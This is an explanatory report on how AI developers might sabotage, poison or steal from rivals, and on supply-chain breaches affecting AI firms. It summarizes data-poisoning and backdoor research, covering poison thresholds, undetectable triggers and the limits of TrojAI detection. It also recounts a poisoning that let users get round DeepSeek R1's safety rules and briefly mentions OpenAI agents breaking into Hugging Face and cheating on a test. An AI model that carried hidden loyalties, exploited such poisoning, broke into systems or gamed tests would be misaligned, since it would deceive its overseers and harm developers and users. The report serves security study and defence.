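The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract, but rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). It is unclear whether Tian also lost his wages. Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that he forfeited them on top of the 500,000 yuan, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan was equal to his wages plus some of the company's legal costs.

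ByteDance insiders say that Tian at first denied the attack and blamed another intern. In a podcast released on 12 October 2026, he admitted interfering with a fellow intern's programs about five times over roughly ten days. He said this intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and stopping their work, and that he did not want the resources for himself. Former colleagues, three of whom gave their names, allege that he disrupted two projects over about four months, and that one was a video-generation model of strategic importance to ByteDance.

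The team may have taken so long to suspect anyone because, by the colleagues' account, the faults came and went. A training job spread over many machines can fail because of the hardware, data, settings or code, and when a fault disappeared after a change, nobody could be sure the change had fixed it. The colleagues say Tian joined the meetings where they tried to work out what was wrong. On 30 July somebody found the altered code by chance.

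If this is right, one intern with ordinary access held up a project at one of China's largest technology companies for months. A rival would have needed someone with the same access. Tian's grievance is enough to explain what he did, and similar grievances were behind most of the older sabotage by employees.

In a more destructive case, on 3 September 2024, an engineer in Beijing surnamed Wang logged in to servers that his department no longer had permission to use. He failed to find his own department's files, ordered the deletion of another department's, and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before staff stopped it. It affected about 89 terabytes of data and halted the other department's projects, which included several AI models. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), which cites Red Star News, reports that Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison and had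 to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan. A court dismissed his appeal in June 2026. The report doesn't mention a motive or a rival.

Wang's employer could at least see that its files were disappearing. Tian's colleagues had to work out whether anyone had done anything at all.

### A worse model or a disloyal one

Banerjee and Aarne use "model sabotage" to mean making a model worse and "model subversion" to mean making it serve the attacker. Their meaning of sabotage is narrower than the usual one. Sabotage could leave a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own or more expensive to run.

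Sabotage that makes a model less capable is easier to notice than sabotage that gives it a hidden behaviour. Developers measure their models' abilities all the time, so they would see a large drop even if they had never thought about sabotage. A model with a hidden behaviour can score as well as one without it, so the developer would have to search for the behaviour without knowing what it was.

Testers can find a general political slant by asking enough political questions, but a backdoor can stay dormant throughout testing. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about what they call a secret loyalty, where a model pursues the attacker's interests in many situations, without a trigger, and adapts to avoid being caught. They thought models were not yet capable of this. The break-in at Hugging Face makes that judgement look dated, although cheating on a test falls short of secretly serving an outsider.

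Banerjee and Aarne also thought that, given how capable AI was when they wrote, attackers were unlikely to invest heavily in making models worse. States have historically sabotaged military technology, such as Iran's centrifuges, or critical infrastructure. At the time, the two researchers saw no urgent race between the US and China to build human-level AI, and AI was not yet essential to developing weapons. They expect state sabotage once AI becomes central to weapons and as important as critical infrastructure.

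Those conditions may not be far off. By the paper's own figures, the potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. The paper's argument is about governments, but AI developers have been racing each other for years, so a company could have a motive to delay a competitor well before a state does.

The study also leaves out attacks that slow AI development by introducing faults into training systems, although Banerjee and Aarne consider them "quite plausible", especially in an intense race. Tian's actions were closer to such an attack than to changing what a model learns.

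### Poisoned data

Data poisoning means placing harmful material in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves. A rival can attempt it without inside access because developers collect much of their data from the public internet, where anyone can publish.

In a 2025 experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although it had trained on over 20 times as much data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the data, which would make the largest models the safest.

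The crude backdoor in the main experiment made the model produce gibberish when a chosen phrase appeared. The experiment did not show that so few documents could plant behaviour more useful to an attacker, such as writing insecure code, and it did not test models as big as the leading ones. Banerjee and Aarne think the finding probably extends to models of any size, but the leading model they imagine elsewhere in their study has 5 trillion parameters, nearly 400 times as many as the largest one tested.

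Later work makes poisoning look harder to filter out. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues found that an AI model failed to remove poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour to expect. Betley and colleagues found that a model can acquire a backdoor even when neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears anywhere in its training data. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique for detecting either kind of attack. But they discuss both as threats to the later stages of training, where most of the data is private and an attacker would usually need an insider.

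At least one outsider has poisoned a commercial model. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get round the model's safety rules. Pliny co-wrote the account of this, so it counts as an admission. The poisoning loosened the model's restrictions but did not make it worse at its work.

Public data is also hard for a company to use against a rival. An attacker cannot control whether a particular developer will collect the material, keep it after filtering or train on it in a way that has the intended effect. AI developers also draw on much the same internet, so a company that poisoned it would have to keep the poison out of its own models. A list of exactly which documents to avoid would be damning evidence if discovered.

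### What limits the damage

Developers regularly save copies of a model during training and record each copy's error rate on test data. If someone tampers directly with the weights, the error rate usually jumps, and the developer can go back to the last good copy. The developer can also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and check that the model it serves to customers still matches. That check is much harder during training, because the weights are supposed to change.

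The cost of going back depends on how soon the developer notices. If a training run takes 100 days and costs $200 million, a developer that discovers the damage after one day loses about $2 million of work. One that discovers it after three weeks loses about $42 million of work and three weeks of its lead.

Saved copies do not help much if the cause is still there. Tian's former colleagues say they kept rerunning jobs, and anyone who restarts from a good copy with the same altered code will have the same trouble. If the data was poisoned, returning to an earlier copy works only if the developer knows which data to leave out.

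Filters remove some poisoned data before training begins. But the datasets contain trillions of tokens, so Banerjee and Aarne expect that even an extraordinarily accurate filter would let through enough to matter. Stricter filters also discard good data. If a filter wrongly discarded 2 percent of a 100-trillion-token dataset, the developer would lose 2 trillion tokens, which might make the model worse.

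Performance tracking works best for detecting large, sudden losses. A developer has no undamaged version of its model for comparison, so it can't easily tell that the model is 3 percent worse than it should be. Rerunning the training may not help, because the process involves chance and auditors may be unable to reproduce the original result. Banerjee and Aarne are probably right that a serious loss of ability is fairly easy to detect, but it is harder to prove that somebody caused it.

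### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

The largest public effort to detect hidden behaviour was probably TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. It focused on finished models because many organisations use models whose training data they never see. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways of finding a backdoor.

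One way to find a backdoor is to look for statistical oddities in the weights. This is fast because it doesn't require running the model, and it works best on small models when the investigator has others to compare them with. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. Another way is trigger inversion, which works backwards to find the input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, particularly as the models grew, but it takes far more computing.

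Neither approach is adequate for today's large language models. The number of possible inputs is enormous, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the direction of a conversation rather than a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues conclude that these models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Techniques that worked on one type of AI, such as image recognition, also often failed on another.

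Even a positive result can be hard to interpret. Models sometimes learn false shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these "natural" trojans much like planted ones. An investigator who finds a trojan may therefore have found a flaw that nobody intended. The programme also found no way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance. Its methods could reduce the threat, but the defender could not be certain that nothing remained.

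An AI developer checking its own model has advantages over the organisations TrojAI mainly had in mind, because it has the training data, the saved copies and the records of who changed what. Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing every saved copy, both by questioning the model and by examining its internal workings, which would help to narrow down when something changed. They are more hopeful than Reese and colleagues about examining the internal workings, and think it can often reveal backdoors that questioning alone misses. But leading developers also have the largest models, in which backdoors are hardest to find, and a test that misses a backdoor once may miss it every time.

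### What would a competitor want?

A commercial rival would probably most want to cause an unexplained delay. If a developer's model comes out two months late, the rival has two more months to win customers, and the developer may blame its own engineers. Secretly degrading the model would often have the same result, because the developer would notice the poor scores before release and postpone the launch.

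Hidden behaviour is more useful to a state than to a competitor. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence poisoning an American coding model so that it writes exploitable flaws only into American software. The flaws give Chinese intelligence access to banks and military systems, which a competitor would have little use for. Chinese technology companies also gain market share in this scenario, but only after researchers discover the backdoor nine months later. A company hoping for that benefit would need its victim to find the backdoor, and investigators would then look for whoever planted it. Customers might also lose confidence in AI models generally, including the attacker's.

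A competitor might want to plant hidden behaviour in a rival's model for espionage. Developers use their own models to write code and increasingly to do research, so a model that leaked the material it worked on would be an exceptionally good source of secrets. But planting such precise behaviour would probably require an insider with access to the later stages of training, and that person could copy the research instead.

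Banerjee and Aarne also warn that executives might build secret loyalties into their own companies' models. Executives have less need to break in, can often override security rules and can pass off unusual access as legitimate work. This would be a serious abuse, but it would harm customers and the public rather than a competitor.

Delaying a rival has a drawback similar to that of spying through a backdoor. The most reliable way to slow a rival's training run is through an employee, and most employees who could do this also know valuable details of the rival's methods. A company willing to take the legal risk of recruiting one would usually gain more by asking for those details. Sabotage becomes the better choice when a few weeks' delay would decide who wins a large contract.

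## How much do shared suppliers expose AI developers to one another?

AI developers compete with one another but depend on many of the same suppliers, so a company that can't recruit a rival's employee may find that a supplier already has what it wants. Nvidia designs many of the chips they use. TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and its own secrets have leaked to one of its suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out data centres. Data contractors recruit the doctors, lawyers and engineers who write and grade training examples. Much of the software that connects all this is open source, so anyone can read it and use it for free. Some suppliers are also competitors. Google rents chips to Anthropic and owns a stake in it, but its Gemini models compete with Claude.

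Suppliers differ in what they can learn about a developer. A chip maker knows how many chips the developer has ordered, which reveals the scale of its plans but little about its methods. A cloud company runs the machines that hold the weights, although contracts and encryption restrict what its staff can see. A data contractor has to know which skills the developer wants to teach its model and what the developer counts as a good answer, which is close to an algorithmic insight. The volunteers who maintain an open-source component usually learn nothing about its users, but an attacker who takes control of the component may gain access to the passwords of every company that runs it.

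### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

The best-known supply chain attack began at SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software helps large organisations manage their networks. In 2020 intruders secretly altered the updates that SolarWinds sent out, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders had exploited, or roughly 0.6 percent of the 18,000.

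The security company FireEye discovered the attack in December 2020, about nine months after the first altered updates went out, because it was one of the victims. Its staff noticed that someone had registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account, and traced the intrusion to Orion. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Russia denied it. The intruders also read some of Microsoft's source code, the sort of material a competitor would want.

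XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in most versions of Linux, the operating system on most servers. It was maintained by one volunteer. From 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan submitted useful improvements, while other accounts, perhaps belonging to the same people, pressed the volunteer to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to release new versions, and in February 2024 put a backdoor in one. A Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, found it the next month while testing something else, after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. By then the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. Many experts suspect a state, largely because the work took so much patience, but that is weaker evidence than the US government had against Russia.

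Microsoft's president estimated that at least 1,000 engineers worked on the SolarWinds attack, which is the number RAND assigns to its highest grade of attacker. An AI developer could pay that many people but could hardly keep them all quiet. The XZ operation apparently needed only a few people and little money, so a developer could afford to copy it. But the developer would have to guess which components its rival would still be using more than two years later.

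These attacks are also hard to aim at a single company. An intelligence service has many targets, so it can use many of the networks it gets into. A company that wants to reach one rival gains nothing from the thousands of other organisations that install the same update, and any of them could detect the attack and report it.

### Why customers left Scale AI

Scale AI supplied training data to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. In June 2025, Meta bought 49 percent of the company for $14.3 billion. Meta's shares carried no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). But Fortune (2025) reported that Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, went to work on Meta's most ambitious AI project and stayed on Scale's board. It also reported that he planned to take a few Scale employees with him.

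Other developers worried that Meta could now see what they were working on, according to OODA Loop. Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to pay it about $200 million that year but reportedly decided to leave, according to a Reuters story based on unnamed sources and cited in *Google may cut ties with Scale AI after Meta's $14.3B stake* (Çelebi, 2025). Microsoft and xAI were also reportedly pulling back.

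OpenAI's reasons for leaving Scale are less clear. Its finance chief said just after the deal that it would keep working with Scale. Within a week, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out the work, but said it had begun doing so before Meta invested (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Scale had provided only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, so leaving was easy.

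There is no public evidence that Scale passed any customer's secrets to Meta. The customers who left were reacting to the risk. Meta's lack of voting rights in Scale would have done little to reassure them, because Wang still knew what Google had asked Scale to produce. Developers face the same problem whenever a researcher moves to a rival, but the head of a data contractor may know about several developers' projects at once.

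Much of the work probably went to Scale's competitors, including Mercor, a young company whose annualised revenue grew from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025. That month Scale sued Mercor, alleging that Eugene Ling, a former Scale executive, had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, some about strategy for a large customer, and shared them with Mercor after joining it (Axios, *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor*, 2025). Mercor said that it had never opened Ling's files and had offered to have them destroyed. If Scale's allegation is true, information about a customer can leak from one supplier to another even when none of the customer's own employees leave.

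### The breach at Mercor

LiteLLM is an open-source component that programmers use to connect their software to AI models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, criminals published two altered versions of it that stole passwords and other credentials. They had got in through Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM used to check its software for security flaws. According to LiteLLM's own account, *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes. They affected more than 2,500 organisations, according to *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (OECD, 2026), a summary that the OECD marks as AI-generated.

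Nolan (2026) reports that Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI, confirmed that it had been breached and that the breach was connected with LiteLLM. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, though it is unclear how the gang got it. The data reportedly included source code, recorded interviews and the personal details of more than 40,000 people.

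The breach at Mercor may also have exposed details of how its customers choose, label and train on their data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Google was understood to be assessing the damage, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by early April. Nobody has confirmed that any developer's training secrets got out. Meta's pause doesn't prove that they did, because Meta owned nearly half of one of Mercor's main competitors, so pausing was probably easier for it than it would have been for OpenAI.

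Mercor survived the breach. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July the company was discussing a new investment that would double its valuation to $20 billion. Dina writes that Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach, but lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. A developer that leaves a good supplier also has to find a replacement.

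Lapsus$ put the stolen data up for auction. A developer could have bought material about its rivals without breaking into anything, although US law treats knowingly buying a stolen trade secret as theft. No developer is publicly known to have bid. A winning bidder would want to keep the purchase secret, but would have to trust a criminal gang to do the same.

At least one other group seems to have used the data. In April, a small group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. They reportedly combined details from the Mercor breach with the login of someone who worked for a contractor that tests Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks, according to Bloomberg's reporting, cited in Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it was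 investigating and had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. There is no suggestion that the outsiders obtained the model's weights. Anthropic still lost control of who could use its most restricted model, even though its own systems may have worked as intended.

LiteLLM tightened its security after March, but on 21 October attackers got it to publish another version that stole credentials. According to LiteLLM (2026), the attackers had to defeat several independent controls this time. Earlier, in May, another campaign altered more than 170 software packages, including one that the French developer Mistral AI provides for customers to use its models. Like SolarWinds, Mistral was the trusted supplier whose product had been altered.

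The March attack shows that compromising a supply chain no longer takes a state's resources. But the criminals wanted credentials they could sell or use for extortion, and didn't much care which companies the credentials came from. A rival would have needed Mercor in particular to install the altered version during those 40 minutes.

Competing developers that share a supplier have a reason to warn each other about a breach. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked the sharing of incident reports and threat intelligence second in importance among all the measures they considered. They ranked coordinated response plans designed for complex AI supply chains third for cost-effectiveness.

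### When the supplier is a rival

AI developers also use each other's products. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tool and that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard in the industry, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for comparisons and safety tests. Anthropic was worried about what its customer would learn, but customers also have reason to worry, because a coding tool may receive unfinished code, failed experiments and questions that show what its user is trying to do.

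This second worry came up in September 2026, in an argument over credit for a famous mathematical result. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. They were collaborating personally, not as part of an Anthropic project. They used several AI models and put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the best-known question in the field.

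Buckmaster had asked OpenAI staff beforehand whether the model had been trained on those Codex sessions or had access to them. They told him the model did not look up user data but did not answer the question about training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and was "not accusing anyone of anything".

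In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before its publication. It added that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The next day, OpenAI said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

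The two statements are consistent because the second covers a shorter period. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, asked about all the work older than two months. Buckmaster dates the pair's breakthrough to 15 August, so if OpenAI is right, the most valuable drafts played no part. The second denial doesn't cover the pair's preliminary results, which they had built up over most of a year.

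OpenAI also points out that the proofs differ significantly. On a related problem, the Euler equations, the pair had proved a breakdown when an outside force acts on the fluid, while OpenAI's agents had proved one without an outside force. This is good evidence that the agents did not copy a draft. It is weaker evidence about whether training on earlier conversations had made the model better at this kind of mathematics. That effect would be hard to detect even with full access to the training data, and no outsider has published a check for it.

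Andreas Thom, a mathematician in Dresden, has raised a similar question about another OpenAI result. He had spent months working on related problems in ChatGPT and was surprised when OpenAI's model took the same unusual approach. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Thom his conversations had not entered its training data and that the model could not reach them, but that Thom thinks this reply addressed only direct access. He does not claim to have proof. In June he turned off the setting that allows training on his chats, which does not affect earlier ones.

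One leak in Buckmaster's case is undisputed, and it came through a rumour rather than through Codex. OpenAI says it began its effort on 1 September after hearing that two major problems had been solved. Its agents had a proof four days later. OpenAI says it later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Knowing that somebody may have solved a problem is enough to help a rival decide where to use its computing power.

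### Has a competitor sabotaged a rival through a supplier?

As of early December 2026, no AI developer is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival through a shared supplier. The people who altered LiteLLM in March were criminals seeking credentials. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which many developers rely on, but nobody is known to have ordered it. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic abruptly restricted Windsurf's supply of Claude. This hurt Windsurf, but it was not sabotage, because Anthropic acted openly.

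The closest parallel may be a dispute about Polish trains. A repair company won a contract to service trains made by Newag, which had wanted the work itself. The repair company then found that the trains would not start. Security researchers hired to investigate said in 2023 that the trains' software contained code to disable them if they spent time at competitors' workshops. Newag denied putting the code there and sued the researchers. If the researchers are right, Newag used its position as supplier to make a competitor look incompetent.

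Leaks through suppliers are far more common than sabotage because nobody has to intend them. A specialist who writes physics problems for one developer may later write them for another, and will remember what the first one wanted. Sabotage requires someone at the supplier to damage a customer's work on purpose and risk losing its other customers. Meta would have put its $14.3 billion investment in Scale at risk by having Scale send Google bad data, and Google could stop buying from Scale at any time.

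Data contractors still deserve the most attention of any supplier, because they produce some of the private training data that an outsider would struggle to poison. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares outside data to hardware components, since both can carry an attack from further up the supply chain. It recommends that developers isolate and screen all outside data, but acknowledges that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Bad examples in a delivery nearly always come from a contractor's carelessness, so a developer that finds some will probably assume that cause even if they were planted.

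## When would attacking a rival pay?

A determined company could probably find some way to rob or damage a competitor, yet the public record contains few that did. One likely reason is that attacking a rival is usually a bad bet. On average, an attack pays only if:

**chance of success × gain > cost + chance of exposure × loss**

The gain is what the attacker gets beyond what it could have got lawfully. The cost is what the attacker spends whether or not the attack works. The loss is everything that exposure brings, including fines, damages, prison, cancelled contracts and staff who resign. Investigators can expose an attack whether it succeeds or fails, so the chances of success and exposure don't have to add up to 100 percent.

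The table applies this to three thieves, using invented figures. The first is a publicly listed company that steals a rival's training method. The second is an employee who copies files in the hope of getting a better job. The third is a company that commits the same theft as the first, but its government will neither prosecute it nor help foreign courts.

| | Listed company | Lone employee | Sheltered company |
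|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gain | $200 million | $4 million | $200 million |
| Cost | $10 million | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Chance of exposure | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Loss if exposed | $2 billion | $5 million | $100 million |
| Average result | −$510 million | +$1 million | +$60 million |

For the listed company, the loss from exposure accounts for $600 million of the $610 million on the right-hand side, and the theft would pay only if the chance of exposure were below 4.5 percent. But the assumed loss of $2 billion is far more than courts have usually taken from companies that stole. If the company expected to lose only the $245 million that Uber gave Waymo, the theft would pay. In this example, fear of losing customers, government contracts and researchers deters the company more than the courts do.

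The employee's theft pays because the employee already has access to the files and so spends almost nothing. An outsider who had to spend $1.5 million to reach them would lose half a million dollars on average. The employee would also lose money on average if the chance of exposure rose above about 40 percent.

Attacking a rival is a terrible bet for the listed company but a good one for the sheltered company, only because the sheltered company would lose less if exposed.

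The people who decide whether to attack a rival may not share the company's incentives. An executive who orders a theft risks prison while shareholders collect most of the gain, which should make executives more cautious than the table implies. But a middle manager whose bonus depends on this year's launch may find theft attractive even when it is a bad bet for the company, especially if the manager expects to have left before anyone finds out.

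### How the number of rivals matters

Economists study sabotage as a move in a contest, where competitors spend resources they can't get back to win a prize. A competitor can improve its own performance or damage a rival's. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, give an example from the 1890s, when the owner of the National Cash Register Company employed salesmen to follow competitors' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel the orders they had just placed.

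The theory began with research on pay within companies. If a company promotes whoever performs best, an employee can get ahead by working harder or by making a colleague look worse, and a bigger gap between the winner's pay and the loser's encourages both. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) showed that narrowing the gap somewhat is efficient because it reduces uncooperative behaviour, though it also gives people less reason to work hard.

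In the standard model, a competitor increases its sabotage until the drawbacks of doing more would outweigh the benefit. That benefit is the increase in its chance of winning, multiplied by the difference in value between winning and losing. Sabotage should therefore increase with the size of the prize and decrease with the expected punishment.

*Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000), a study of lobbying, concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon. It is more likely when there are few competitors, because anyone who weakens one rival also helps all the other rivals.

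A simple version of the model shows how strong this effect is. Suppose each firm starts with one unit of effort, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. An attacker can either destroy half a unit of one rival's effort or add half a unit to its own.

| Number of equal firms | Attacker's chance at the start | After halving one rival's effort | After adding half a unit of its own |
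|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 60% |
| 3 | 33% | 40% | 43% |
| 5 | 20% | 22% | 27% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.5% | 14% |

If sabotage halves a rival's one unit, the attacker in a two-firm contest has one of the remaining 1.5 units, and its chance of winning rises from 50 to 67 percent. With five firms, it has one of 4.5 units, and its chance rises only from 20 to 22 percent. The victim's chance falls from 20 to 11 percent, and the other four firms share those nine points equally. If the prize were worth $10 billion, the attacker would gain about $1.7 billion with two firms but only $220 million with five. Each of the three bystanders would gain as much as the attacker without taking any risk, so each firm would rather another firm did the sabotage.

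If destroying half a unit of a rival's effort costs the same as adding half a unit of one's own, sabotage is the better choice only when there are two firms. Stealing a training method works much like adding effort, because it improves the thief's own work and the thief doesn't share the benefit with other rivals. Sabotage therefore becomes less attractive much faster than theft does as the number of developers grows.

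Developers differ in strength. Suppose one of five firms has four units of effort and the others have one each. A small firm that halves the leader's effort raises its own chance of winning from 12.5 to 16.7 percent, but halving another small firm's effort raises it only to 13.3 percent. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that most research points to the most able competitor as the main victim. They suggest that a contest's organizer should hide interim results so that competitors don't know whom to attack. AI developers have no such organizer, and they publicize their own benchmark scores.

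### Do people behave as the model predicts?

Saboteurs hide what they do, so economists mostly study sabotage through laboratory experiments and sport. In the laboratory, people sabotage each other more when the gap between the winner's and losers' prizes is wider. Similarly, Spanish football teams committed more fouls when their league began awarding three points for a win instead of two.

Punishment also affects how much rivals sabotage each other. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) describes a study of 1,422 judo fights before and after a 2009 rule change that reduced the penalty for one kind of unsporting defence. Fighters used it considerably more after the change. Weaker fighters were more likely to use it, and stronger ones were more likely to face it. A separate study of 9,646 British horse races found that jockeys interfered with each other more when the better horses carried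 extra weight to even up the field. Close contests seem to encourage sabotage, which is a concern in AI because several companies have models of similar quality.

Some sabotage isn't done for money. In one experiment, people received a fixed wage however well they did, but some still paid to damage others' results once they could see how they ranked.

The prediction about the number of rivals matters most for AI developers, but there is much less evidence on it. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite an experiment that found no effect of group size. But in that experiment, an act of sabotage hurt every opponent at once, so no bystanders could share the benefit, and the experiment could not test Konrad's argument.

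Sabotage in sport and laboratory games also carries much lighter penalties than corporate crime. A footballer who commits a foul risks a free kick or a red card, and a student in an experiment risks a few dollars. These studies are better evidence of what makes sabotage more or less common than of how often a company would risk a criminal trial.

The model omits a good deal. Economists usually assume that the prize is fixed, so whatever one competitor loses the others gain. But sabotage that made customers distrust AI in general would shrink every developer's prize, including the attacker's. The model also has one winner, whereas the second-best AI developer can still earn billions. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that economists have hardly studied contests in which the victim can pay for defences. Halving a rival's effort is also an extreme case. ByteDance's intern had inside access and allegedly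 held up two projects for months, but those projects were a small part of the company's work.

### What could change the sum?

An attack is more likely to pay if the first developer to succeed takes most of the prize. In the invented example, the listed company's theft would pay if the gain exceeded $1.22 billion. Leaders who believe that a small lead in AI will become permanent could easily put the gain that high. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can help to build better ones.

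In Amegashie's two-player model, the players put everything into their own work until the prize reaches a certain value, beyond which they put all their additional resources into sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first to build AI as capable as the best humans would win everything, partly because rivals could steal from the leader or disrupt it. They may well be right, but a company's decision whether to attack depends on how large its leaders believe the prize is.

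A large customer can reduce the gap between first and second place by dividing its orders, but this only partly removes the incentive to attack a rival. The US Air Force divided its rocket launches between Boeing and Lockheed, and Boeing's staff still took Lockheed's documents to win the larger share.

**Lawful substitutes.** Hiring a rival's researchers, reading its papers and studying its products can provide much of what a thief would take. Suppose the sheltered company could get $140 million of the $200 million benefit by hiring. Theft would then add only $60 million, or $30 million on average. That is less than the $40 million in cost and expected loss, so theft would no longer pay, even with a government's protection. A company that can't hire a rival's staff or buy its products has more to gain from stealing, and restrictions on trade and migration could put some Chinese developers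 in that position. Distillation, where available, also reduces the value of stolen weights, whether or not the copying is legitimate.

Chowdhury and Gürtler report laboratory evidence that people sabotage less when the victim can retaliate. The threat of retaliation deters sabotage only if the victim can tell who did it, and one of the studies they cite found less sabotage when the saboteurs' identities were revealed. AI developers compete with the same few companies for years, so they have many chances to retaliate and many legal ways to do it, such as suing, cutting off access to a product or hiring away a team. But retaliation can escalate. In another experiment, players who could answer retaliation with more retaliation sometimes ended up only harming each other.

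AI agents are reducing the cost of breaking into computer systems. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, AI-assisted attacks have risen markedly since September. In its post of 24 November, the agency said that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This made attacks cheaper, faster and more persistent, though the attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

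How much cheaper attacks change the sum depends on who is attacking. The attack itself accounts for only $10 million of the listed company's $610 million, so even free hacking would hardly change its decision. The lone employee's cost is already close to zero. Cheaper attacks make the most difference to outsiders with little money and little to lose, such as criminals and perhaps very small companies. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) partly supports this, judging that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed and scale.

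AI could affect a large company's decision far more by changing the chance of exposure than by saving hackers' salaries, because the listed company's calculation depends so heavily on exposure. If agents did most of the work, fewer people would need to know about the attack, so fewer could confess or go to the police. But agents can leave detailed logs, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, and they can attack targets that nobody chose.

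AI also helps defenders. Richard Horne, chief executive of the NCSC, said in remarks for its annual report on 3 November that AI "is enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He still warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, because organisations have tolerated old weaknesses for so long. A leading developer that fixes flaws promptly may therefore become harder to break into, while its less careful suppliers become easier targets.

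### The argument that states will sabotage AI projects

The best-known argument that sabotage will become normal is about governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was running Scale AI when they wrote the paper.

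*Superintelligence Strategy* considers a state trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that alone controlled such AI might develop weapons that made its rivals' nuclear arsenals useless. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. The paper argues that rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails, and would rather disable it than wait.

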